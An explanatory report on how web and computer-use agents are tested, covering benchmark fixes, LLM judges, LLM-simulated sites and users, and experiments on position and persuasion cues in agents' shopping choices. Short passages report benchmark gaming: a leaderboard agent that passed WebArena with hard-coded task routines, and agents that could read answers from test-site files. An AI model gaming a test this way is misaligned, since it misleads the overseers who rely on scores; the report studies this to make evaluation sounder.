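WebArena Verified, the revised release of WebArena, tries to fix such problems with reworded tasks and corrected reference answers, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). Its new checks examine either the agent's response or the requests that the browser sent to the site. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, its data is also under version control, which makes it easier for two teams to confirm that they used the same test. However, *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the benchmark's 812 tasks because the copy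 of Wikipedia they needed wouldn't download.

Checking the browser's requests can fail an agent that completed its task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* tests an agent called Baya, which can work through a site's programming interface instead of its buttons. When Baya creates a requested forum post this way, the browser never sends the expected request, so the check rejects the run. For such tasks, the paper went back to WebArena's original outcome checks but kept the new wording.

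It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the test caused a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into real agent failures, checker errors, broken tasks and unclear cases. Two language models labelled 150 runs independently and disagreed on the verdict or the category for 74 of them. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74, and 30 of the runs on which the models had agreed.

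An agent can also pass without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) found that STeP, then the top agent on WebArena's leaderboard, contained ready-made routines for the benchmark's tasks, such as finding a user's profile on the forum. WebArena had no hidden tasks to check whether STeP worked on anything else.

An agent could also take a shortcut by reading the answers in a test site's files. To make this harder in WebForge, Yuan and colleagues encrypt the data and make the code hard to read. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could trigger the right events without understanding the task, and they haven't tested how easily one could do so deliberately. Li and colleagues confirm that an agent that does nothing fails, which is a simple check any tester could copy.

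### How often do LLM judges agree with people?

Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4o agreed with people only 68% of the time when it judged web agents. The figure comes from *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o compared two agents' attempts at the same task and chose the better one or called a tie, rather than judging whether each agent succeeded. The comparisons covered 25 tasks on the live web.

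People also found this difficult, and the majority vote of a new group matched the original choices on only 63.2% of the tasks, mostly because people disagreed about what counted as a tie. GPT-4o did better, at 79%, when it received the text record without the animated screenshots. The 68% is therefore poor evidence of how often a judge would wrongly pass a failed booking, especially now that GPT-4o is an old model.

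Newer studies use judges to decide whether an agent succeeded. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 trajectories. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a judge with a hand-written state check on the same 120 runs. The judge matched people's verdicts on 95 runs, while the state check matched them on 113, partly because a screenshot can look right when the underlying data is slightly wrong.

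The judge in WebArena-Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with people on 89.5% of individual criteria. The sample had about 2.6 criteria per task. If the judge graded all of them and its errors were independent, it would agree with people on every criterion in about 75% of tasks (0.895^2.6). Actual agreement should be higher because programs check some of the criteria.

Judges do much worse on some questions. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge had to decide whether agents had broken policies that required some interpretation. It reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%, and the two agreed in only about 40% of cases. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with people in 80% of cases, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how common each verdict is.

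The effect on a benchmark depends on the kind of error:

```
measured success = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × w
```

Here p is the true success rate, m is the share of successes that the judge rejects, and w is the share of failures that it accepts. If m and w are both 10%, agents with true rates of 40% and 60% score 42% and 58%, so the better agent still ranks higher. But if the weaker agent writes more convincing reports and the judge accepts 40% of its failures, it scores 60% and ranks above the better agent. A tester should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each agent.

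People's verdicts are not fully reliable either. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that another benchmark's human annotators had marked as successful, and rejected 8. In one rejected run, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress with a mobile screenshot. If an LLM judge were scored against the annotators' verdicts, correctly marking this run as a failure would count as an error.

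## Can a language model play the part of the website?

A simulator model reads the agent's action and writes a plausible next page. It doesn't need the code and database that a self-hosted site requires, even when an AI system writes them, so one model can simulate a shop, an airline or a bank without anyone building those sites. No order the agent places reaches a real company.

The first step of the stapler task might look like this:

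```
SIMULATOR RECEIVES
task      find the cheapest stapler and put it in the basket
history   page "Search results: stapler", by relevance
action    select_option('21', 'Price: low to high')

SIMULATOR WRITES
page      "Search results: stapler", by price
          [44] link "Staples, box of 1,000"   £1.20
          [48] link "Bright mini stapler"     £3.10
          [52] link "Pico pocket stapler"     £4.95
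```

The previous page listed only two staplers, at £7.40 and £4.95. A real shop would have looked up the rest in its database, but the simulator had to make up the Bright mini stapler and its price. It therefore invented the answer to the task, and it has to keep that answer the same on every later page.

This also limits how a tester can check the result. A state check has no stored data to read, so a model usually has to read the invented pages and give the verdict.

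### How WebWorld learned to write pages

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained a family of simulators with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They define the next page like this:

```
s(t+1) ~ P( · | I, h(t) )

h(t) = s(0), a(0), s(1), a(1), …, s(t), a(t)
```

I is the instruction, and h(t) is the history of pages and actions through the latest action. The symbol "~" means that the simulator draws the next page at random, using the probabilities P it assigns to the possible pages. Although s is labelled a state in the paper, it is only the text of a page, which would be an observation in the formal loop. The simulator has to use the history to infer anything the shop should have stored.

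Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the pages real websites returned. Xiao and colleagues collected these pages in three ways. Programs that clicked buttons and filled in forms at random produced 293,000 trajectories, agents that set their own goals produced 38,000, and agents with assigned tasks produced 94,000. Although the simulator is meant to keep careless agents off the live web, collecting its training data involved random actions there. The full training set of 1.06 million also includes existing agent recordings, trajectories converted into other page formats, and general text data.

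Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld's predictions tend to be too optimistic, with outcomes that suit the agent's action. They don't trace the cause, but two features of their method may explain it. First, the training data included few clicks that did nothing. The researchers removed steps at which the page didn't change, because slow connections and failed page loads often caused them, and kept only the successful runs of agents with assigned tasks. Second, the simulator receives the agent's instruction, which a real website wouldn't.

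This matters in the stapler episode, where a newsletter offer blocked the agent's first click on "Add to basket". A simulator biased toward success might put the stapler in the basket anyway, and then an agent that never closes pop-ups would score as well as one that closes them.

WebWorld's two quality scores both depend on an LLM judge. For the Factuality Score, the judge compares the simulated page with the real one and grades whether the simulated page shows the action's correct effect. For the Web Turing Score, the judge sees both pages without labels and picks the more realistic one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated page about half the time.

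| Simulator | Factuality, GPT-4o judging | Factuality, Claude Opus 4.1 judging | Web Turing, GPT-4o judging | Web Turing, Claude Opus 4.1 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWorld-8B | 70.1% | 67.6% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 72.8% | 43.2% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 36.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 27.3% | 17.4% | 11.7% |

WebWorld-8B started as Qwen3-8B, so the training made a large difference. However, the paper attributes the low scores of untrained open models mostly to output in the wrong format. The largest version, WebWorld-32B, scored 71.0% on factuality.

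Neither score measures whether the details are right. The factuality judge checks for the right kind of effect, not an exact match, so a results page in the correct order could score well even if the stapler prices are wrong. Such a page may be good enough for practising how to sort a list, but not for testing whether an agent found the cheapest item.

### Predicting only what changes

Most actions change only part of a page, so a simulator that rewrites the whole page mostly copies text. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the work into two steps. Their simulator first describes the change in words, such as "the basket now contains one Bright mini stapler", and then applies that description to the current page. They trained an open model, GPT-oss-120b, on the first step only. For the second, they rely on the model's general ability to follow instructions.

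When an action changed only part of the page, the simulator's description matched the real change 97% of the time. About 36% of the actions in the evaluation led to a substantially different page. GPT-5 graded the predictions for these actions on four criteria, and they averaged 3.4 out of 4, but about 12% were completely wrong.

DynaWeb's simulator receives only the current page and the latest action, without the earlier history that WebWorld uses. If a shop's pages don't show what is in the basket, the simulator has no record of what the agent put there three pages ago.

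### Built for training, not testing

Both teams built their simulators mainly to train agents. In *DynaWeb*, an agent practises on simulated runs of up to five steps, mixed with recordings of real ones. It then completed 31.0% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 26.7% for the best alternative that Ding and colleagues tested. When the simulator was GPT-oss-120b with no extra training, the agent completed only 20.9%. After Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 trajectories made with WebWorld, the model's success rate on WebArena rose from 9.8% to 20.7%.

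A simulator can also help an agent plan. The agent proposes several actions, the simulator predicts the result of each, and another model chooses the most promising. With WebWorld as the simulator, this method raised the success rate on the small MiniWoB pages from 64.3% to 65.5% when GPT-4o chose, and to 67.5% when GPT-5 chose. Xiao and colleagues conclude from these modest gains that simulators are more useful for producing training data.

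The training results show that the simulated pages are right often enough to learn from, at least when real ones supplement them. Agents trained only on DynaWeb's simulated runs tended to do worse than agents that imitated recordings. Training can tolerate many errors if they average out over thousands of runs, but a test has to distinguish a good agent from a slightly worse one. An error that favours one of them can reverse the result.

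A direct check would be to run a dozen agents on both a self-hosted shop and a simulator of the same shop, then compare the two rankings. Neither *WebWorld* nor *DynaWeb* reports such a comparison. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluation of environments' fidelity as under-researched. Until someone publishes such a comparison, there is little reason to trust a purely simulated site to show which of two agents of similar ability is better.

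Researchers have nevertheless used language models in this role since ToolEmu (2023), in which Ruan and colleagues had a language model simulate an agent's software tools to look for risky behaviour without real consequences. A mistake the agent makes in such a simulation can be worth knowing about even if the simulator is a poor guide to success rates.

### How accurately can a model update stored data?

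*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests the simulators themselves, using 400 samples from 167 environments. In these environments, an agent uses software tools to do things such as manage investments, check login codes or block dates in a property calendar. None of the environments is a website, so the simulators don't have to write pages.

For each sample, the simulator received:

- the environment's full stored data before the action
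- the agent's call to a tool
- the program code that carries out the call

The simulator then had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the stored data. Liu and colleagues ran the code itself to get the correct answer. The simulator's data counted as correct only if its changes left every field exactly as the code did.

The table shows how often seven models got the data right, without extended reasoning:

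| Model | No changes (100 samples) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% |

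The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because a model that always reported "no changes" would score 100% there. Many models reported no changes on some samples that contained five or more.

The partial recovery in the last column comes from repetitive actions, because ten identical changes are much easier to simulate than five different ones. In one sample, the agent blocks ten consecutive dates, so the simulator only has to write the same entry ten times.

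Some of the groups are small, so the team also built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The models were right on 53% to 81% of samples with one change and on 1% to 6% with five.

Extended reasoning helped only a little. On the samples where data had to change, the models' scores ranged from 10.0% to 23.0% without it and from 19.0% to 24.7% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 10.0% to 19.0%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%.

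### Is the test too strict?

Some failures were unavoidable. When an agent checks a login code, the tool stores the exact time from the computer's clock, which the simulator can't predict. In one such sample, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that had to change and got four of the values right, but it failed because its time was 34 seconds off.

It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Liu and colleagues report, for six of the models, how many failures with three or more changes involved a value that depends on the moment the code runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are:

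```
samples with 3 or more changes       250
correct                               44   (18%)
failed                               206
failed, with a run-time value         47   (23% of 206)

correct if all 47 had passed          91   (36%)
```

The same calculation gives 30% to 42% for all six models. These estimates are generous, because many of the forgiven failures also contained other mistakes. The strict rule makes the simulators look worse than they are, but even without it they would usually get the data wrong when several things have to change.

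Other errors came from rules that the simulators made up. In one sample, an agent submitted three wildlife observations, which the real code accepts. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected all three as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected valid latitudes. In another sample, DeepSeek replied that a task was already complete when the data it had been given listed the task as in progress. Invented rules like these could make an agent fail a test, which is the opposite of the problem with WebWorld's optimism.

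A model can also write the correct reply but update the data incorrectly. On samples with five changes, GLM-5 wrote the exact reply 90% of the time but got the data right only 2% of the time. The agent would receive the expected confirmation and have no reason to check the data. On a simulated website, a page might confirm an order that is missing from the account history ten steps later.

Applying these results to websites is difficult. A web simulator doesn't have to predict hidden timestamps, and a page usually shows only a few of the changes behind it, which should make the task easier. But the simulator normally has neither the site's code nor its stored data, and the models tested here had both. Newer, stronger models may also do better. *EnvSimBench* is best taken as a warning about tasks in which an agent changes several things and relies on them later, such as bookings and account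 settings.

### How errors add up over a run

Even a very accurate simulator can have trouble with long tasks, because small error rates compound over a run, as they do in Mind2Web's task scores. If the errors are independent, the chance that every page in a run is right is:

```
right 95% of the time, 5 steps       0.95⁵  ≈ 0.77
right 95% of the time, 20 steps      0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
right 95% of the time, 50 steps      0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08
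```

If a simulator is 95% accurate at each step, only 36% of 20-step runs are free of simulator errors. Getting 95% of those runs completely right would require about 99.7% accuracy per step. WebArena-Pro allows agents 50 steps.

DynaWeb's figures imply a similar rate. If its simulator gets 3% of small changes and 12% of full-page changes wrong, it gets about 6% of all steps wrong. At that rate, 73% of five-step runs and 29% of 20-step runs would have no errors. This estimate is approximate because the two error rates come from different measures, but it fits the paper's finding that agents learned best from simulated runs of about four or five steps. Shorter runs taught them too little about completing a task, and in longer ones the simulator's mistakes built up.

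The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Errors may cluster on difficult pages, which would leave more runs free of errors. But the simulator also uses its own earlier pages as input, so one mistake can cause others. If it omits the open newsletter offer from one page, every later page will be missing it too.

Many errors are harmless, such as a wrong headline in a part of the page that the agent never uses. A tester still has to find out which errors mattered, and that may mean reading the failed runs one by one.

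### Fixed rules for each action

One way to reduce errors is to decide in advance what every action does. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, had Claude Opus 4.5 simulate an iPhone in 205 scenarios that test whether agents notice requirements the user didn't state. A single readable file for each scenario lists the apps and settings, their current values, the available actions, and what each action changes and returns. It also contains rules that the simulator can see but the agent can't.

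In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. If the agent only connects the AirPods, each listener will hear a different stereo channel, and one earbud will be much louder than the other. The agent should also centre the balance and switch on mono audio, which sends the same sound to both earbuds. Under the hidden rules, changing the mono setting pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again.

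A file for the stapler shop might contain this:

```
ACTION     add_to_basket(item)
CHANGES    basket: item added
           items in basket: increased by 1
FAILS IF   newsletter offer is open
RETURNS    name of item, items in basket
```

These rules leave an optimistic simulator much less room to ignore the pop-up. The file also records the basket's contents, so the tester can compare the final values with the expected ones.

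Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose Claude Opus 4.5 because it was the most consistent of the simulators they tried. When they repeated identical sequences of actions, its results were 98.6% consistent. This figure measures agreement between runs, not accuracy, so a simulator that wrongly left the podcast playing in every run would score 100%.

Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the 16 models tested as agents, which could have given it an advantage. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter argue that it didn't, because the rules determine every response and the simulator never receives the marking criteria. As an agent, Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% of scenarios, behind GPT-5.2-pro (48.3%) and GPT-5 (44.9%). The scores are low partly because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it.

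Writing such a file takes much less work than building a website, but somebody has to think of the rules. If the file has no rule for an item selling out, the simulator has to guess what happens. This version of the method also can't test whether the agent can find a small link on a crowded page, because the agent receives only short messages about apps and settings.

### Code for the facts, a model for the words

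Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, go further and don't let the language model change the stored data at all. They divide the state into facts, which ordinary code controls, and content, which a model writes. Each action has two stages, shown here in simplified notation:

```
facts′   = code(facts, action)
content′ ~ model(facts′)
```

The code runs first and always gives the same result for the same facts and action. The model then writes content to fit the new facts. In the stapler shop, the code would hold the prices, the stock and the basket, and the model would write the product descriptions and reviews. The model could no longer lose the basket or change a price in the shop's records, so the tester could use a state check again.

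Feng and colleagues add two safeguards. The model has to fill in a fixed set of fields, so the code can reject an item that has no price. To keep a place the same on every visit, the code also converts its coordinates into a number that fixes the model's random choices. A planet in their fictional galaxy therefore looks the same when the user comes back, although nobody stored its description. (This presumably works only as long as the model and the software that runs it stay the same.)

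These safeguards can't stop the model from writing something false. It could fill in every field correctly and still describe a stapler as half price this week when the code contains no such discount. An agent that relied on the description might choose the wrong product.

*Web World Models* demonstrates the idea with examples such as a travel atlas and a card game. The idea should suit shopping tests well, but someone has to write the shop's code. That makes it similar to the sites that AI systems write in advance, except that the model keeps adding content while the agent uses the site.

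As another remedy, Liu and colleagues propose giving the simulator the complete stored data at every step, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the data from the history. This prevents one kind of error, in which the simulator loses earlier data such as the contents of a shopping basket. But the models in *EnvSimBench* were given both the complete stored data and the program code, and they still failed most of the samples with several changes.

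Extra training helped somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters for the job, and it got the data right on 45.3% of all samples, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models. But with five changes, it was right only 2% of the time. A tester who has the code should therefore run it, and use a language model only for the parts of a site that have no code.

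### When a model plays the user as well

Some tests also need a user for the agent to talk to, and testers often simulate that user with a language model too. ThinkingBox does this with its hotel customers. The simulated user can introduce errors even when the tools and data are real, and these add to any errors in the environment.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured these errors using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

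The simulated customers were easier to help than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, while a person might mention a return and wait for the agent to ask for the order number. People also complained more when something went wrong.

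The agent succeeded less often with four simulated users than with human users, although other researchers had trained those four models to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models had trouble following the task instructions, not because they were more realistic. A success rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person.

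The researchers tried telling the simulator to act more like a real customer, using GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some habits moved closer to people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator in the main study scored 76.0, and groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. This was a small trial, and a better prompt might work.

The choice of simulator can also change an agent's score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that Seshadri and colleagues found success rates on τ-bench's shopping tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. That is much more than the gap between the leading agents on WebArena-Pro, so the choice could easily change the ranking in a close comparison. Agents scored higher with simulated users than with people on moderately difficult tasks but lower on hard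 ones, so a tester can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. The errors were also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 agent configurations with simulated customers and compared an LLM judge's ranking with one based mostly on programmed checks of the results. The rank correlation was 0.94, and 0.93 when a different model played the customers. But when two agents had nearly equal success rates, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time. Both rankings came from the same simulated conversations, so the study is better evidence about the judge than about whether real customers would put the agents in the same order.

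Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons. They then recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. They warn that their figures may not apply to web tasks. The same procedure would suit simulated websites, with a self-hosted site replacing the people.

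## How do experiments show what sways an agent's choices?

Many choices that people leave to a web agent have no correct answer. If a customer asks only for "a good stapler", a tester can't mark the agent's choice right or wrong, but can still find out what influenced it. The tester randomly varies one feature of the page, such as which stapler comes first, keeps the rest the same, and compares how often the agent picks each product.

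The reasoning is the same as for edits to a recorded page. If an agent chooses the Harrow stapler in 60 of 100 runs when the stapler is at the top of the page and in 35 of 100 when it is at the bottom, the change in position almost certainly caused the difference, regardless of the stapler's quality.

A live shop can't show whether a product's position sways an agent, because shops tend to put popular products at the top. An agent that keeps buying the top product may be responding to its position or to whatever made it popular. An experiment can isolate the effect of position by ordering the products at random.

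### A mock shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a sandbox for such experiments. ACES is a mock shop whose results page shows eight products in two rows of four. The researchers took the listings from Amazon in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The agent opens the shop in a real browser, receives a screenshot and picks one product. In the prompt, the researchers tell it that the customer has no particular requirements and that it should choose what would suit a typical person.

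The team generated 500 versions of the page for each category. For each version, a program did the following:

- shuffled the eight products
- raised or lowered every price, rating and number of reviews by a random amount
- put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products
- put an "Overall Pick" tag, which signals the shop's endorsement, on one of the others
- put a low-stock warning on one of the products that had neither tag

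The program chose prices without regard to position, so over thousands of pages the top row held cheap and expensive products about equally often. A statistical model can therefore separate the effect of each feature, even though many changed at once.

Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose among products. It gives each product a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

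```
score   =  row + column + tags + price + rating
           + number of reviews + the product itself

chance  =  exp(score) / sum of exp(score) for all eight
```

The last part of the score covers whatever else makes a product attractive, such as its brand. The model estimates how much each feature adds to the score from the agent's choices.

If all eight products are identical, their scores differ only by row and column. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. The first column subtracts 0.297, the second adds 0.557 and the third adds 0.416. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baselines and add nothing.

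```
                      col. 1    col. 2    col. 3    col. 4
top row      score     0.927     1.781     1.640     1.224
             exp       2.53      5.94      5.16      3.40
bottom row   score    −0.297     0.557     0.416     0
             exp       0.74      1.75      1.52      1.00

sum of the eight exp values               about 22.0

top row, second place       5.94 / 22.0   =   27%
bottom row, first place     0.74 / 22.0   =   3.4%
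```

If position had no effect, each place would get 12.5% of the choices. But the statistical model predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product eight times as often in the best place as in the worst. The most-chosen place is different for the other two AI models in this experiment. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product about 37% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third product in the top row about 20% of the time.

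These percentages are predictions from a fitted model, not counts from a shop with eight identical products. The model assumes that the top row helps by the same factor in every column. If that is wrong, the figures for individual positions will be somewhat off, but the top row's advantage is too large to result from this assumption.

If Claude Sonnet 4 would normally choose a product 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" tag lowers this to 8.9% and an "Overall Pick" tag raises it to 24.3%. These figures assume the product's position stays the same. Sellers who pay for an advert usually get a better position, so the drop to 8.9% doesn't mean that advertising harms them.

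Researchers can also use the model to convert an effect into an equivalent price change. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on the logarithm of price is −1.623, so a seller whose product moved up a row could multiply its price by exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, and keep the same share of sales. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offsets a price increase of only 17%.

### Choices with one right answer

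In separate tests, Allouah and colleagues made one product clearly the best. Some prompts named a budget, colour or brand that only one product matched. The newest models almost never failed these, although Claude Sonnet 4 picked the wrong colour in 3.8% of trials.

In the other tests, all eight products were identical except that one had a lower price or a higher rating. The prompt didn't mention either. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

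| Difference | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price 1% lower | 0.5% failed | 9.3% failed | 1.0% failed |
| One price 10% lower | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| One rating 0.1 higher | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% |

Older models did much worse. GPT-4o missed the higher-rated product in 71.7% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the 1% discount in 63.7%.

Missing a 1% discount costs the customer almost nothing. The reasons for missing it matter more, and the agents' explanations suggest at least two. In some runs, the model described all eight products as identical, so it had probably misread the screenshot. Better vision would help in those runs, but not in others where the model mentioned the lower price and its explanation gave a preference for the standard price or dismissed the lower one as a display error.

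### Taking away the web page

Position effects could come from how models read screenshots. To check this, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment without a web page. The agent received the eight products as a ranked list of data, without pictures, and replied with the number of its choice. The prices, ratings and tags varied as before.

The position effects persisted. By the same calculation as above, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose an identical product about 30% of the time if it appeared first and 4% if it appeared last. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place. The evidence for Gemini 2.5 Flash is weaker, because the team ran 100 trials per category instead of 500, and only third place differed clearly from last.

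The tags had the same general effects as on the page, but often much larger ones. This table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| | Sponsored, page | Sponsored, list | Overall Pick, page | Overall Pick, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 5.4% | 24.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 1.8% | 19.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 8.9% | 42.6% | 72.7% |

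A test without a browser can therefore show that an influence exists and usually its direction, but not how strong it would be on a page. It can also mislead testers about the effect of layout. On the page, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the top left position 11.5% of the time, slightly below chance and fourth out of eight, even though it chose the first position in the list most often.

"Position" can also combine several factors. If a harness numbers the products in a screenshot, product 1 is usually at the top left, so *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) separates label order from location in the image.

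A data-only test can also hide a position effect if it gives the agent everything at once. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about fictional people and events. The agents had a search tool and a tool for opening documents, but no web pages. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The researchers swapped the order of the two documents that supported an answer.

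Putting the misleading document first made Opus 5 give the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. But when the researchers put all the evidence into the prompt, they found no clear order effect in nine of the ten models.

Opus 5's wrong answers probably resulted from what it chose to read. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 trials and never answered wrongly in those. In the other 142, it was wrong 43% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem, since it was wrong in 69% of the trials in which it opened that document.

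The comparison is imperfect because agents in the search condition started with nine-word extracts, while the others had the full text. The results are still compatible with those from ACES. The agent could work out the answers to the questions from the evidence, but a choice between eight decent staplers often has no clear winner, so position can matter more.

### Editing pages on the way to the agent

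ACES required a purpose-built shop. Cherep and colleagues used WebArena's existing shop and wrote a program called ABxLab that edits each page before the agent receives it. The program can change a product's price or add a sentence under its title.

In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the basket. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products and ten added sentences, two of each type:

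| Type of cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority | Wirecutter, a review site, has made the product its top pick |
| Social proof | The product is a best seller |
| Scarcity | The product is a limited edition |
| Negative framing | The buyer can't return the product |
| Incentive | Buy one, get one free |

Each sentence appeared on the first product, on the second or on neither, which made 1,500 set-ups. The team tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

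The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between how often each group chose the product with a given advantage and how often it chose the alternative. With only two products, a 47-point gap means the group chose the product with the advantage about 73% of the time and the other about 27%.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Added cue | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
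| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0* |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9* | −0.9* | 0.5* | 88.8 |
| People | 5.0* | 9.4* | 9.9 | 4.0* |

An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from zero. For negative sentences, the cue counts in favour of the other product. GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product was shown first about 94% of the time, so nothing else on the page had much effect on its choices.

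The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of products that had equal ratings, then edited the prices to match as well. When only the ratings matched, Llama 4 Maverick chose the cheaper product 93.2 points more often. Once the prices also matched, the product that had been cheaper lost its advantage. The model had therefore responded to the price itself, not to something that often goes with a low price, such as a plainer description.

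Matching the products also increased the effect of the added sentences, from 13.4 points to 53.3 for GPT-5 and from 37.2 to 55.9 for Claude Sonnet 4. Averaged across models, the Wirecutter sentence had the largest effect, followed by "buy one, get one free" and the best-seller claim.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased and much easier to influence than people. Whether the agents are biased depends on what counts as a bias. A customer who asks for the better product may want the agent to favour a higher rating, and choosing the cheaper of two equally rated products is sensible. A Wirecutter recommendation is also useful if it is true. The effect of viewing order is the best evidence of a fault, because the order in which an agent views two products carries no information about their quality.

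In ABxLab, most models favoured the product they viewed second when the ratings matched. Claude Sonnet 4 did so by 38.3 points, although it had preferred the first position in the ACES list. ABxLab instructed the agent to avoid unnecessary actions. After looking at both tabs, the agent could buy the second product immediately but had to switch tabs to buy the first, so some of the effect may be a preference for the shorter route.

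The human comparison supports a difference between people and agents, but the size of that difference is uncertain. The sample was small, at thirty people, and they were paid to take part in research rather than spending their own money. Any careless clicking would have pulled all the human effects towards zero. The people also saw only the original pairs, so there is no human figure to compare with the 50-point effects in the matched pairs.

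### Measuring a cue in money

Choice rates are a poor measure of strong cues. If an agent picks the product with the cue every time, the tester can't tell whether the cue was just strong enough or far stronger than it needed to be. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) raise the price of the product with the cue until the agent chooses it only half the time, and use the size of that increase to measure the cue's strength.

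Their agents didn't use web pages. The model received two short product descriptions as text and replied "Left" or "Right". Each product appeared equally often in each place, and each carried the cue equally often. These are some of the results for GPT-4o choosing headphones:

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Price increase it offset |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral fact | about 100% | 2.0% |
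| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-selling, with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 72% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the other product came with the same fact in negative form, that 1 in 10 buyers returns it. The difference in wording affected GPT-4o's choice more than a price difference of one fifth. This is a clearer case of bias than a response to an endorsement, because both wordings give the same information.

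In the first row, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with an extra sentence when two products were otherwise equal, even if the sentence contained nothing persuasive. The presence of a sentence, rather than its meaning, may also explain part of the effect in ABxLab's matched pairs, because only one product in each pair had an extra sentence. Meaning must matter too, because ABxLab's ten sentences had very different effects and the negative ones pushed agents away.

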